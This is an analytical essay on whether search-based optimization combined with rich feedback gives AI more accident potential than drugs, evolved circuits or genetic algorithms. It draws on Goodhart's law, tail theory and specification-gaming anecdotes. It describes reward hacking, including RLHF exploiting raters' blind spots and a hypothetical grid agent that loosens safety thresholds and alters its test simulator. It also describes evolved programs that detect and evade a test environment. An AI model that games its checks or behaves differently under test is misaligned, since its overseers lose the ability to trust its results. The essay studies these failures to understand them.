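# What distinguishes AI from other optimized technologies in accident potential

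## Technologies made by search, and the claim that AI stands apart

People design most engineered things by assembling parts they understand. A bridge engineer can say what each part does, how much load a girder takes and what would happen if a bolt sheared. Other things come from search. A drug company screens a library of molecules and keeps the few that act on a disease. An AI company adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, the layers of simple calculating units behind most modern AI, until its outputs score well. The makers of such a molecule or network often cannot say what each part contributes and know mainly that the whole thing passed their tests.

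An optimized technology is an artifact whose important details came from search rather than from a designer. Examples include screened drugs, trained AI systems, circuits that researchers evolve on chips, trading strategies that firms select on past prices, and the products of genetic algorithms, which copy, mutate and recombine candidate solutions and keep the fittest. Any of these can cause unintended harm. One hypothesis is that AI is unusually prone to this because it alone combines a very large search with rich feedback from the real world.

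### Search and design

*Search versus design* (Flint, 2020), an essay on how engineers come to trust what they make, states the distinction most clearly. In design, people start from materials they understand and build up step by step. In search, they write an objective function, a rule that scores every candidate, and run a process that evaluates many candidates and keeps the best. Training a neural network is also search, although it works by making many small changes to one object, each in the direction that improves the score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert review, describes this procedure for today's general-purpose models. When the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between its units. Over billions or trillions of examples, these adjustments produce the patterns the model relies on, without any programmer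 writing them. The amount of search is how much selection goes into an artifact, whether by comparing separate candidates or by adjusting one object, and it can be measured in candidates tested, bits of selection or computation.

Flint considers a deliberately easy case. Someone who has never heard of sorting algorithms needs a program that sorts lists of integers from smallest to largest, and will use it where a single wrong output kills people. They could train a neural network or write a program from scratch in Python. Conditions for training the network are close to ideal, because the trainer knows exactly what a sorted list is, can generate unlimited examples, and understands the full range of possible inputs. But even if the network passes every test, infinitely many lists remain untested, and the trainer has no evidence about lists longer than the longest one tested or integers larger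 than the largest. To trust the network in every case, Flint would work out what each piece computes, write that down as fragments of ordinary code, and check whether the fragments together form a correct sorting procedure. That amounts to recovering the understanding that the author of the Python program had from the start.

Flint argues that designed things come with this understanding because designers produce both an artifact and a simple, accurate story about it. A programmer can use a database by thinking of rows in a table, without tracking which bits are where in memory. Designers even reject arrangements that would work because nobody could understand them. A search can succeed without such a story. Most programs that run at all are tangled, so a search that selects only for performance will very probably end at a tangled one. People then have to rely on black-box testing, which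 means feeding in inputs and checking outputs without looking inside, and Flint thinks this is adequate only for simple artifacts. Aviation regulators, by contrast, approve a new aircraft partly on the basis of the manufacturer's account of how each subsystem works.

The sorting example sets a very high standard. Few systems have to be right every time, and a human clerk would fail the same standard. Designed systems can also be hard to understand, since hurried programmers write plenty of code that their colleagues cannot follow. Medicine has long relied on tests of drugs, whose action on the human body is complex. The prescribing label of modafinil, a drug for wakefulness, lists its mechanism as unknown, and doctors gave patients aspirin for decades before anyone could explain how it worked.

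Generative AI is opaque in a way that ordinary software is not, as Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a 2025 essay. A video game character speaks a line because a programmer put it there, whereas nobody can say precisely why a model summarizing a financial document chooses one word over another. But the essay also calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" (quoted by the blogger Reece, 2025), although the drug cases are a precedent. If AI stands apart from other technologies, ignorance of its inner workings cannot be the whole reason.

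### Objectives, proxies and accidents

The objective is the score that a search tries to raise. It is called a fitness function in evolutionary methods and a reward in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the consequences of its actions. It is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, the robot can get the maximum reward by disabling its own camera or covering the mess with something opaque. Scoring well on the objective in a way its designers did not want is called specification gaming, or usually reward hacking when the objective is a training reward. The robot can also cause damage without gaming the objective. If the objective is only to move a box across the room and a vase stands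 in the way, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because the score does not account for vases. The designer could add a penalty for knocking over vases, but not for damaging every socket and wall. How quickly a proxy diverges from the real aim as selection grows stronger depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed.

Amodei and colleagues define accidents as unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design of AI systems, and add that the problem arises in almost any engineering discipline. A wider definition is more useful for comparing technologies: an accident is harm that neither the makers nor the users intended, whether or not anything malfunctioned. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress that "accidental" means unintended, not random or malfunctioning. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, give an invented example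 in which a program that runs power plants for profit makes a lot of money during a heat wave by switching output up and down so fast that the turbines fail and the grid goes dark. The software did what it was built to do, but its objective left out wear on the machinery.

Arnold and Toner class this as a failure of specification. They also describe failures of robustness, in which a system malfunctions on unfamiliar inputs, such as a skin-cancer app trained mostly on pale skin, and failures of assurance, in which people cannot adequately monitor or control a system while it runs. The hypothesis about search and feedback applies most directly to specification, and less to problems such as a sensor disabled by a storm.

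Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe the usual division of AI risks into misuse, where people use AI unethically, such as by faking video for political disruption, and accidents, where systems behave in unintended ways. They think this division leaves out a lot because it covers only the last link in a chain of causes. Their main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had disabled that brake because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, at a time when they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

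Nobody wanted that death, so it was an accident in the wide sense, though not a blameless one. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger has pointed to a finer legal scale, from intent through oblique intent (a side effect that the person knew would follow), recklessness and negligence down to accident, meaning harm that nobody could have been expected to foresee. The engineering sense of "accident" also covers recklessness and negligence, and a side effect that a company foresees and accepts is a borderline case. The product in the Uber case contained a trained network, but a manager or an engineer made the fatal choice. In comparisons between fields, such a crash is therefore weak evidence about what search does.

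Accident potential depends on how likely a technology is to cause unintended harm and how large that harm could be. An evolved circuit that fails whenever the laboratory warms up may fail often, but it has almost no accident potential if it controls nothing important.

### Feedback that selects and feedback that corrects

"Feedback" covers two things that can have opposite effects. Selecting feedback consists of the test results that the search uses to choose between candidates, and it favors whatever scores well, even for a bad reason. Correcting feedback is what people learn about failures, in testing or in use, and can act on. It lets them notice the bad reason and change the objective, the product or the rules for its use.

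John Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, shows how feedback that helps people correct faults can be spoiled when it is used for selection instead. A software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers fix some faults, but they also find it easiest to stop the software from issuing the messages, so that it fails silently. This doesn't help customers, and the executive can no longer see where the faults are. Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards answers that human raters approve, has the same structure. Raters systematically overlook some mistakes, and training will favor behavior that falls into those blind spots. Selection alone can cause this, even if the model isn't clever.

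Correction can also fail without any bad intent, because the harm takes too long to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and no laboratory test of ordinary length would have revealed what it did to people. The harm became clear only after whole populations had been exposed for decades.

These analogies don't show how often hidden faults outnumber repaired ones. Correction also comes in degrees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers gather complaints from users after release and update their systems. Some of the faults they find would never have appeared in the laboratory. The report also notes an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release often seem to overstate how useful a system will be in practice because they miss the complexity of real tasks. The richness of real-world feedback therefore depends on how much each test reveals and how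 closely its conditions match those of use. Several years of patients' records reveal much more than a pass mark from a crude simulator, and they come from conditions much closer to those of use.

### The hypothesis, field by field

In these terms, the claim fits on a chart with the amount of search on one axis and the richness of real-world feedback on the other.

Drug discovery searches widely, but its early tests measure little more than whether a molecule binds to a protein or improves the condition of a mouse, and only a handful of candidates reach human patients. Researchers who evolve hardware run each candidate circuit on a physical chip, where any of the chip's physics can affect the result, but every trial takes real time, so they can test comparatively few. Genetic algorithms can try many candidates, though mostly in simulated worlds, where a winning solution may be a simulator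 exploit, which works only because of an error in the simulation. Firms search for trading strategies using records of past prices, which do not react to the trader, and a finished strategy acts on the world only through its orders to buy and sell.

AI is said to involve a great deal of both search and feedback. The search uses enormous amounts of computation. The feedback includes text and images from across the internet, the judgments of human raters, mathematics and programming tasks that a computer can check, and reports from users after the system is released.

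That placement can be challenged. Most training text was recorded beforehand, so learning from it is somewhat like testing a trading strategy on old prices. An automatic code checker is a proxy that a model can game, much as an evolved creature games its simulator. AI's position on the second axis depends on how much of its training involves live contact with people and working systems, which varies between models.

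The second axis poses a harder problem for the hypothesis, because richer feedback should make a search safer. Testing candidates under real conditions leaves no simulator error to exploit and brings the proxy closer to the aim. Richer feedback could still raise accident potential for two reasons. First, real conditions include the people who do the scoring, and a search can exploit their mistakes as readily as it exploits a bug. Second, a solution found under real conditions keeps working outside the test, so it does real harm if the objective was wrong, whereas a simulator exploit usually fails in the real world. Both reasons concern selecting feedback. Rich correcting feedback should still lower the risk, so a fair test has to hold it equal. Supporting the hypothesis also requires showing that a large search and rich selecting feedback are more dangerous together than the sum of their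 separate effects. Otherwise, AI would differ from other optimized technologies only in degree.

Other writers attribute the difference to other causes. Arnold and Toner suspect that AI could cause more accidents than the space shuttle or nuclear power, because it will be everywhere and even expert users come to trust it implicitly. Sienicki and Sienicki cite AI's combination of breadth across domains, speed, tool use and wide deployment. Amodei and colleagues come closest to the two axes when they cite reinforcement learning, in which system and environment interact closely, as a reason for concern, along with the growing complexity and autonomy of AI systems. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* instead treats AI as another general-purpose technology, which spreads slowly where safety is critical and will probably have downsides similar to those of earlier technologies.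 Search and feedback could explain little of the difference if the first group is right, and there may be little difference to explain if *AI as Normal Technology* is right.

No single kind of evidence can decide between these views. Theory can establish when stronger selection on a proxy must lower the thing people want, given assumptions about the proxy's errors, but not which assumptions hold for a drug or a chatbot. Controlled experiments provide the best evidence about causes because they can increase the amount of search while holding everything else fixed, although the harm in them is usually trivial. Clinical and market records cover real patients and losses, but the decisions of regulators, doctors and managers make it hard to isolate what the search contributed. Incident reports prove that a kind of failure happens in use. They cannot give its rate without a count of the occasions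 on which nothing went wrong. Estimates that compare the fields can show whether other technologies share AI's corner of the chart, but placing each field requires a good deal of judgment. Differences that neither axis measures, such as how freely a system can act once its makers have released it, can only be addressed by argument.

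## What theory says about searching harder on an imperfect measure

In the simplest model of a search, every candidate has a score, which people can measure, and a true value, which they care about but cannot see. The search tests N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Scores and true values both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, and each is expressed in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread, above or below the average candidate. The correlation between them, written ρ (rho), is 0 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one.

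If true value and score are jointly normal, a candidate's true value equals ρ times its score plus a random remainder independent of the score. The remainder still averages zero when the highest-scoring candidate is chosen, so the winner's expected true value is ρ × m(N), where m(N) is the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Candidates tested, N | Expected top score, m(N) | Winner's true value if ρ = 0.50 | Winner's true value if ρ = 0.63 | Winner's hidden harm if r = 0.20 |
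|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.58 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 2.43 | 0.77 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.43 | 3.06 | 0.97 |

A company that tests 10,000 candidates with ρ at 0.50 can expect a winner 1.93 standard deviations better than average. To reach 2.43, it can test a million candidates, or it can keep testing 10,000 and raise ρ to 0.63. Enlarging a search helps more when it starts small. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 improves the expected winner as much as keeping 100 and raising ρ from 0.50 to 0.77. The returns shrink because candidates become much rarer with each further step along the bell curve. For very large N, m(N) approaches the square root of 2 ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm.

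The same reasoning applies to a harm that nobody measures. If the harm has correlation r with the score, the winner's expected harm is r × m(N), which the last column gives for r = 0.20. Extreme cases multiply faster than the average rises. A candidate picked at random has harm more than three standard deviations above average about once in 740 times, the best of 100 about once in 180, and the best of a million about once in 50. In this model, a larger search adds no harm if r is zero, and it makes the winner safer if safer candidates tend to score better.

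### Drug screening as a test of the arithmetic

Scannell and Bosley (2016) used a model of this kind in *When Quality Beats Quantity* to explain a puzzle in drug research. During the 1980s and 1990s, new methods let each chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules per year, and gene sequencing has become over a billion times faster since the 1970s. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010.

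In Scannell and Bosley's model, a molecule passes a laboratory test if its score clears a threshold, and it is a real success if a second, correlated quantity, representing eventual approval, clears its own threshold. A test threshold of 2.32 standard deviations above the mean passes one molecule in 100, and a threshold of 3.09 passes one in 1,000, so a stricter threshold requires more testing. Scannell and Bosley calculated what share of the passes were real successes. Over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 improved that share more than testing ten times as many molecules did, and in places it could offset a hundredfold change in the number tested. They suggest that many drug researchers would regard a difference of 0.1 as too small to distinguish from experimental noise. When the correlation was very low, increasing testing by several orders of magnitude achieved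 almost nothing.

One good test worked much better than a series of mediocre ones. When one molecule in ten was good enough to succeed, a single test with a 0.9 correlation with the outcome yielded one real success for every 14 molecules screened. Three successive tests with correlations of 0.6 yielded one for every 70. Adding a test could even make decisions worse if it mostly repeated an earlier test and predicted the outcome badly.

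The results were often, but not always, similar when they replaced the bell curve with other distributions. Their explanation for the industry's decline is more speculative. They propose that the best laboratory models led to good treatments, which left little reason to keep using those models, so researchers now work with the less predictive ones that remain. The main lesson for accidents is that a big search on a weak measure mostly produces duds. A dud wastes money, but it hurts people only if later tests fail to detect its faults.

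### The optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law

The winner of a search also tends to look better than it is. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The optimizer's curse* (2006). If three options are all worth nothing, and each is estimated with an unbiased error of one standard deviation, the highest estimate will average 0.85 standard deviations above zero. With 30 options, it will average about 2. Each estimate is unbiased by itself, but choosing the highest one favors options whose errors happen to be positive. The overestimate shrinks when the options differ more in true value, and this pattern still held after Smith and Winkler corrected their simulated figures in 2007.

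Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that marks down every estimate in advance, by more when the measurement is noisier. If the score is true value plus independent noise, a fraction ρ² of the winner's lead in points is real, so at ρ = 0.50 three-quarters of the lead is luck. Searching harder increases both the real part and the part due to luck, and the winner remains the best available choice. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper that applies ideas from physics to AI, makes the same split but goes too far in concluding that stronger optimization does not help and that only better proxies do. The optimizer's curse becomes a safety problem when people trust the inflated score and skip a further test.

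Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the broader idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind it. One of these, regressional Goodhart, is the selection of lucky errors just described. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, calls it the easiest form to beat, because Bayesian correction works against it.

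Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches candidates so unusual that the relationship between score and value no longer holds. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of how abrupt this can be. A text generator gives a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The reward, which partly measures something spurious, is 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the bad answer scores highest. Across the generator's ordinary output, reward and acceptability have a correlation of about 0.88, which would satisfy most testers. If the system draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, average acceptability rises from 0.74 with one draw to 0.84 with four, so a tester who stopped there would see only improvement. With a hundred draws,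 it falls to 0.47 because the bad answer has usually appeared by then.

Causal Goodhart occurs when an action raises the measure, directly or through something linked to it, without advancing the goal. A teacher who alters grades, for example, raises the measure without teaching anyone anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model (a network trained to predict human ratings) may learn to reward length, and selecting answers by its scores then produces padding. Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. The usual example, which may be a legend, comes from colonial India, where the British paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect the money.

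Screening a fixed library of molecules can produce regressional and extremal failures, but the molecules cannot respond to how people test them. A trained system that acts in its environment can also fail causally, and a sufficiently capable one could fail adversarially. In 2022, Gao and colleagues judged their own models too weak to fail adversarially, and warned that the curves they had measured between optimization and true quality might no longer hold once models became capable of doing so.

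### Why the tails matter

The bell curve has thin tails, so extreme values are very rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The difference matters when a score is the sum of a true value and an error. Two strangers whose combined height is extraordinary are probably both tall, but if their combined wealth is extraordinary, one of them is probably very rich and the other ordinary. Likewise, when errors are heavy-tailed, a search that finds an extraordinary score may have found an ordinary candidate with a very large error.

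Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what happens when only candidates scoring above a threshold are kept and the threshold rises without limit. They assume that the error in the score is independent of the true value. They prove that if the error has light enough tails and true value has no ceiling, the average true value of the remaining candidates also rises without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is sufficiently less heavy-tailed, that average falls back to the average for unselected candidates, and the search loses all its benefit. Kwa and colleagues call this second result "catastrophic Goodhart", but the name overstates the harm, because an average candidate is usually useless rather than dangerous.

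They also show that a common safeguard can fail. Developers who train a language model on human ratings usually penalize it for moving away from the model they started with. If the error is heavy-tailed, a model could get an enormous average reward by very rarely producing an extremely overrated answer. This would hardly change its overall behavior, so the penalty would be tiny. Picking the best of n answers is less vulnerable to this problem. According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), the reward this method can reach grows only as a power of the logarithm of n, for a broad class of distributions that includes some heavy-tailed ones.

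Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies by sampling the scores of two openly available reward models, one small and one medium-sized. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, with one ambiguous result, and they take this as a sign that the errors are light-tailed too. But light tails guarantee a benefit only if error is independent of true value, which they doubt holds in practice. In their counterexample, a test is unbiased for every candidate but noisy for ordinary candidates and exact for exceptional ones. The very highest scores go to ordinary candidates with lucky errors, so the gain from searching harder vanishes again. For search to do worse than no search at all, the link between error and value must be less favorable. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, construct a case in which the largest errors tend to fall on the worst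 candidates, and true value sinks to its minimum as selection grows. They also find that true value keeps rising when error and value are jointly normal and value varies more than error, even if the two are correlated. Whether extra search helps, does nothing or does damage therefore depends on facts about the errors that people seldom know beforehand.

### When bad candidates have a small advantage

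*An unethical optimization principle* (Beale, Battey and colleagues, 2020) studies a hidden fault that only some candidate strategies have. Its example is an AI system that searches for profitable ways of pricing car insurance. A few of the strategies discriminate by name (a newspaper found higher quotes for a "Mohammed Smith" than for a "John Smith"), and these may later lead to fines or boycotts that the system's objective ignores. According to the principle, a system that maximizes return is disproportionately likely to choose such a strategy unless its objective makes enough allowance for the risk.

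The result assumes that the strategies' returns are independent random draws. It also assumes that a fixed share of strategies is unethical, and that their returns follow the same kind of distribution as the others' but with a higher average, a wider spread or both. If returns follow a bell curve, any such advantage, however small, makes it almost certain that an unethical strategy will be chosen as the number of strategies grows without limit.

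A search may have to be very large to get close to the limit. Suppose that 1% of strategies are bad and that these return half a standard deviation more on average than the rest. The chance that the winner is bad is then about 3% in a search of 100 strategies, 6% in one of 10,000 and 9% in one of a million. The last figure is about nine times the base rate but still far from certainty. The chance rises faster if returns vary more among the bad strategies.

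Heavy tails make this danger smaller. If returns follow a power law, the odds of a bad choice relative to the odds in a random pick level off at (1 + γ)^ν, where γ is the extra spread of the bad strategies and ν is larger for thinner tails. With ν = 7, a 5% wider spread multiplies the odds by only 1.4, but a 50% wider spread multiplies them by 17. Heavy tails are the bad case for Kwa and colleagues because the heavy-tailed quantity in their model is the error, which overwhelms true value. Beale and colleagues instead model the returns on good and bad strategies alike as heavy-tailed, so very large lucky returns outweigh the small advantage of the bad strategies.

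The same mathematics applies outside ethics and AI, for example to toxic molecules that bind slightly better than safe ones, or to trading rules that earn steady profits by risking a rare ruinous loss. If the faulty candidates have no advantage in score, the search picks them only as often as random selection would. Beale and colleagues recommend ranking the candidates and inspecting the top few by hand, because the result implies that faulty candidates with a score advantage gather there.

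### Counting search in bits

Comparing fields requires a common unit for the amount of search. Keeping the best of N candidates applies log₂ N bits of selection, one for each halving of the pool of candidates. The best of 100 is about 6.6 bits, the best of 10,000 about 13.3, and the best of a million about 20. In the bell-curve model, tripling the bits from 6.6 to 20 does not quite double the expected top score.

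This count does not fit neural-network training, where each step follows the gradient, the combination of small changes that improves the score fastest. Counting a step as one tested candidate would enormously understate the search. In a network with a billion adjustable numbers, the best of a million random changes would improve the score only about 1/6,500 as much as a gradient step of the same small size, because a random change points almost entirely in useless directions. Multiplying the number of steps by a fixed number of bits would not work either, since steps build on one another, rely on noisy samples of data and sometimes undo earlier changes.

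A more general measure, expressed in bits, is how improbable the result was under the system the search started from. A very improbable result need not be a very good one. Kwa and colleagues used gradients to guide a search for short texts that one reward model would overrate, which took about eight hours on a single chip. By their figures, the starting language model would have produced the best text they found about once in 2 to the power 1,900 attempts, or about 1,900 bits. Yet that text's reward was only 2.24, against an average of 0.33.

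The basic formula is no longer credible at 1,900 bits. It would put the top score about 52 standard deviations above average. Nobody has measured a correlation that far out, and extremal Goodhart is a reason to expect that it would not hold. The formula is much better suited to a screen of a million molecules than to a trained network.

### What richer feedback changes

Richer feedback raises ρ. A test in a living animal detects absorption, metabolism and some side effects that a test on an isolated protein cannot, so its results should track the benefit to patients more closely. But any effect a test can detect can also help raise the score. A molecule can score well on the isolated protein only by acting on that protein, whereas a supposed treatment for anxiety might score well in a mouse by making the animal drowsy. The drowsiness would be a real effect that also occurs in people.

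An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose a narrow test has ρ = 0.3 and no correlation with a certain harm, while a rich test has ρ = 0.7 and a correlation of 0.2 with that harm. In a search of a million candidates, the narrow test yields a winner with a true value of 1.46 and average harm. The rich test yields a winner with a true value of 3.40 but harm 0.97 above average.

The winner's harm is the product of r and m(N). If richer feedback raises r, a large search and rich feedback together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects, as the hypothesis about AI requires. But the mathematics does not determine whether richer feedback raises or lowers r. If the richer test exposes the harm and people subtract it from the score, r falls, and if r becomes negative, more search makes the product safer. For example, a drug's score falls when a mouse dies in testing,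 but a chatbot's score may rise when it flatters a rater into a mistaken judgment. The danger of rich feedback therefore depends on how many effects it makes possible that the score does not penalize.

### The size of the harm

All of these formulas measure harm in standard deviations, and one standard deviation could be a mild rash or a regional blackout. They give the chance that a search picks a faulty candidate, but not the harm the fault will do once the product is in use. That harm depends on how many copies people run, what those copies control and how quickly someone can switch them off.

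*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) extends the theory to the size of the harm. The agent in its model knows its environment and perfectly maximizes a fixed proxy based on outcomes. In one example, a programming agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and it alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent acting at random would do little damage because it could hardly get a code change accepted, so the danger comes from the agent's competence.

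Their main theorem sets a minimum on how much information about human preferences the proxy must contain for the agent to be safe. The minimum is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives needed in case the preferred outcomes are unattainable. For the programming agent, they suggest terabytes multiplied by millions or billions, which is more than any designer could supply. They also prove that, under mild conditions, some proxy containing only a little information can still improve on the starting point if designers limit how hard the agent optimizes it.

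Much of this conclusion follows from the assumptions. Marklund and colleagues assume that competent pursuit of an arbitrary goal is far worse than doing nothing, which is plausible for an agent with wide control over the world but false for a molecule or a circuit. They also treat the values of different outcomes as independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but they leave more realistic forms of generalization to later work. The proxy is also fixed, so nobody in the model notices the loosened thresholds and changes the reward. They accept that people can usually patch a particular failure once they have found it, and they suggest continued learning of human preferences as a possible remedy.

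Systems that would each be safe alone can also cause harm together. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, describes "accidental steering", in which several optimizers push their shared environment into a state that none of them anticipated. A formula for the best of N candidates cannot account for this effect because it scores each candidate as if it were the only one in use.

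## Experiments with genetic algorithms in simulated worlds

Researchers who use genetic algorithms in simulated worlds do not have to assume anything about the errors in their fitness measure, because they can run the search and examine the solution that scores highest.

A genetic algorithm starts with a population of candidate solutions, usually random ones. If the goal is a robot that walks, each candidate might be a list of numbers that sets how the legs move. The computer gives every candidate a fitness score, for example by simulating the robot and measuring how far it gets before it falls. This scoring is the only step in the cycle that is specific to walking. Selection then picks parents, favoring high scorers. Crossover makes a child by taking some numbers from one parent and the rest from another, and mutation changes a few of the child's numbers at random. The children replace some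 or all of the old population, and the cycle repeats for many generations.

With 300 candidates and 100 generations, the computer runs up to 30,000 tests. That is about 15 bits by the best-of-N count. This count understates the search because each generation builds on the winners of the last.

### Five cases from digital evolution

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 anecdotes about results that surprised researchers, drawn from 90 submissions requested through the field's mailing lists. The anecdotes represent the work of more than 50 researchers and are sorted into four categories. Two are about failures: misspecified fitness functions, where the score differed from what the experimenter meant, and unintended debugging, where the search exploited an unknown bug. The other two are valid solutions that exceeded expectations and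 convergence with biology.

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving their joints. He scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for legs or snake-like crawling, but got tall, rigid bodies that turned their height into speed by falling over. Some added a somersault to go farther. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before the measurement began. Peter Krcah later evolved creatures to jump, and at first scored them by the highest point their center of gravity reached. Some runs produced motionless towers, so Krcah instead scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. The new winners were long poles with heavy tops, which scored nearly ten times better by toppling head first and swinging their feet into the air.

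In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved programs that scored well because of an error in the simulator. The programs were meant to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, where the plane hooks a cable attached to two drums and a program controls the braking pressure on the drums. Programs earned high scores for putting little mechanical stress on the plane, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They were braking with enormous force. The simulator could not store such large numbers, which rolled over to zero, so it sometimes recorded no force.

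GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it, produced a real case of Flint's worry about a sorting program that passes every test. GenProg scores each candidate program by the number of tests it passes. The tests for one faulty sorting program checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, after which it and all the other candidates received perfect scores.

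Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after damage. They first searched in simulation for the fastest gait at every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed the search would find no gait in which the feet never touched the ground, but it found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This was a valid solution to the problem they had set, and it came from the same kind of search that produces exploits.

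Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time. To study how they withstand harmful mutations, Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, the system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while, then rose because the surviving organisms stopped copying whenever they received the test environment's inputs, which were always the same. When Ofria varied the inputs, organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that copied itself faster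 than its ancestors.

The filter deleted fast copiers that copied quickly in the test environment and kept those that copied slowly there, so organisms could pass the test without knowing about it. As with Wentworth's dashboard, the measurement stopped being a useful warning once selection acted on it.

### Why the harm was almost nil

Deleting the answer files did real but trivial damage. The researchers could usually notice a strange result, patch the score or the simulator, and run the search again, but patching did not always work. William Punch and some physicists used an evolutionary search to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their model, but they ended the collaboration after the next result violated a different physical law.

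A program that exploits a simulator error also tends to fail visibly outside the simulator. Feldt's program would have failed its first trial on real equipment, and that failure would have been an accident if the trial had involved a real plane and pilot. People were safe because nobody was going to install the program without further tests. Sims's falling towers did not depend on a simulator error. A tall body would fall over in the real world too, and the exploit was harmless only because the creatures controlled nothing and could not fall on anyone.

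The collection shows that simple search can game a score without any intelligence in the candidates, but not how often this happens. Lehman and colleagues chose its "greatest hits" from stories that people had volunteered for being surprising, and nobody counted the runs that went as planned. Surprise is also subjective, as they acknowledge, and hindsight makes other people's surprises look predictable. They suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, though this would still rely on self-reports. Such cases are also underreported, because papers usually describe only the final, successful experiment.

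The anecdotes also don't show that longer searches are more dangerous. Feldt's exploit appeared almost immediately and Ofria's only after a delay, but neither researcher varied the amount of search while holding the task fixed. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extends the collection to other kinds of machine learning with 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented. These cases were also chosen for being surprising, so they add variety but don't establish how often such behavior occurs.

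### Evolution guided by language models

Random mutations usually break a computer program. Newer systems have a language model propose the changes, so that a mutation resembles an edit a programmer might make. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's version. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate. AlphaEvolve keeps a database of scored programs, shows several of them to Google's Gemini models, and asks for an improvement. The evaluator runs each changed program, and those that score well become the basis for further changes.

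Because the changes are better than random, the search needs fewer of them. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples from a language model, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions. Users can therefore test each candidate much more thoroughly, with up to about 100 hours of computing.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They usually evolved programs that themselves searched for a solution. Each program might get 100 seconds, in which it could try millions of constructions, so a run of a few thousand programs could cover billions. AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 problems and matched it on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Unlike with the older anecdotes, we know how many problems were tried as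 well as how many succeeded, but there is no matching count of the runs that cheated.

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited loopholes in the set-up, such as a leaky verifier. For example, if a function must be positive everywhere, a computer may check it only at a finite set of points, and a candidate can dip below zero between them. The researchers designed some of their scores to prevent such exploits. In a search for infinitely long cylinders that all touch one another, the system could have exploited rounding errors by proposing nearly parallel cylinders, so the evaluator required the contacts to fall inside a box of fixed size.

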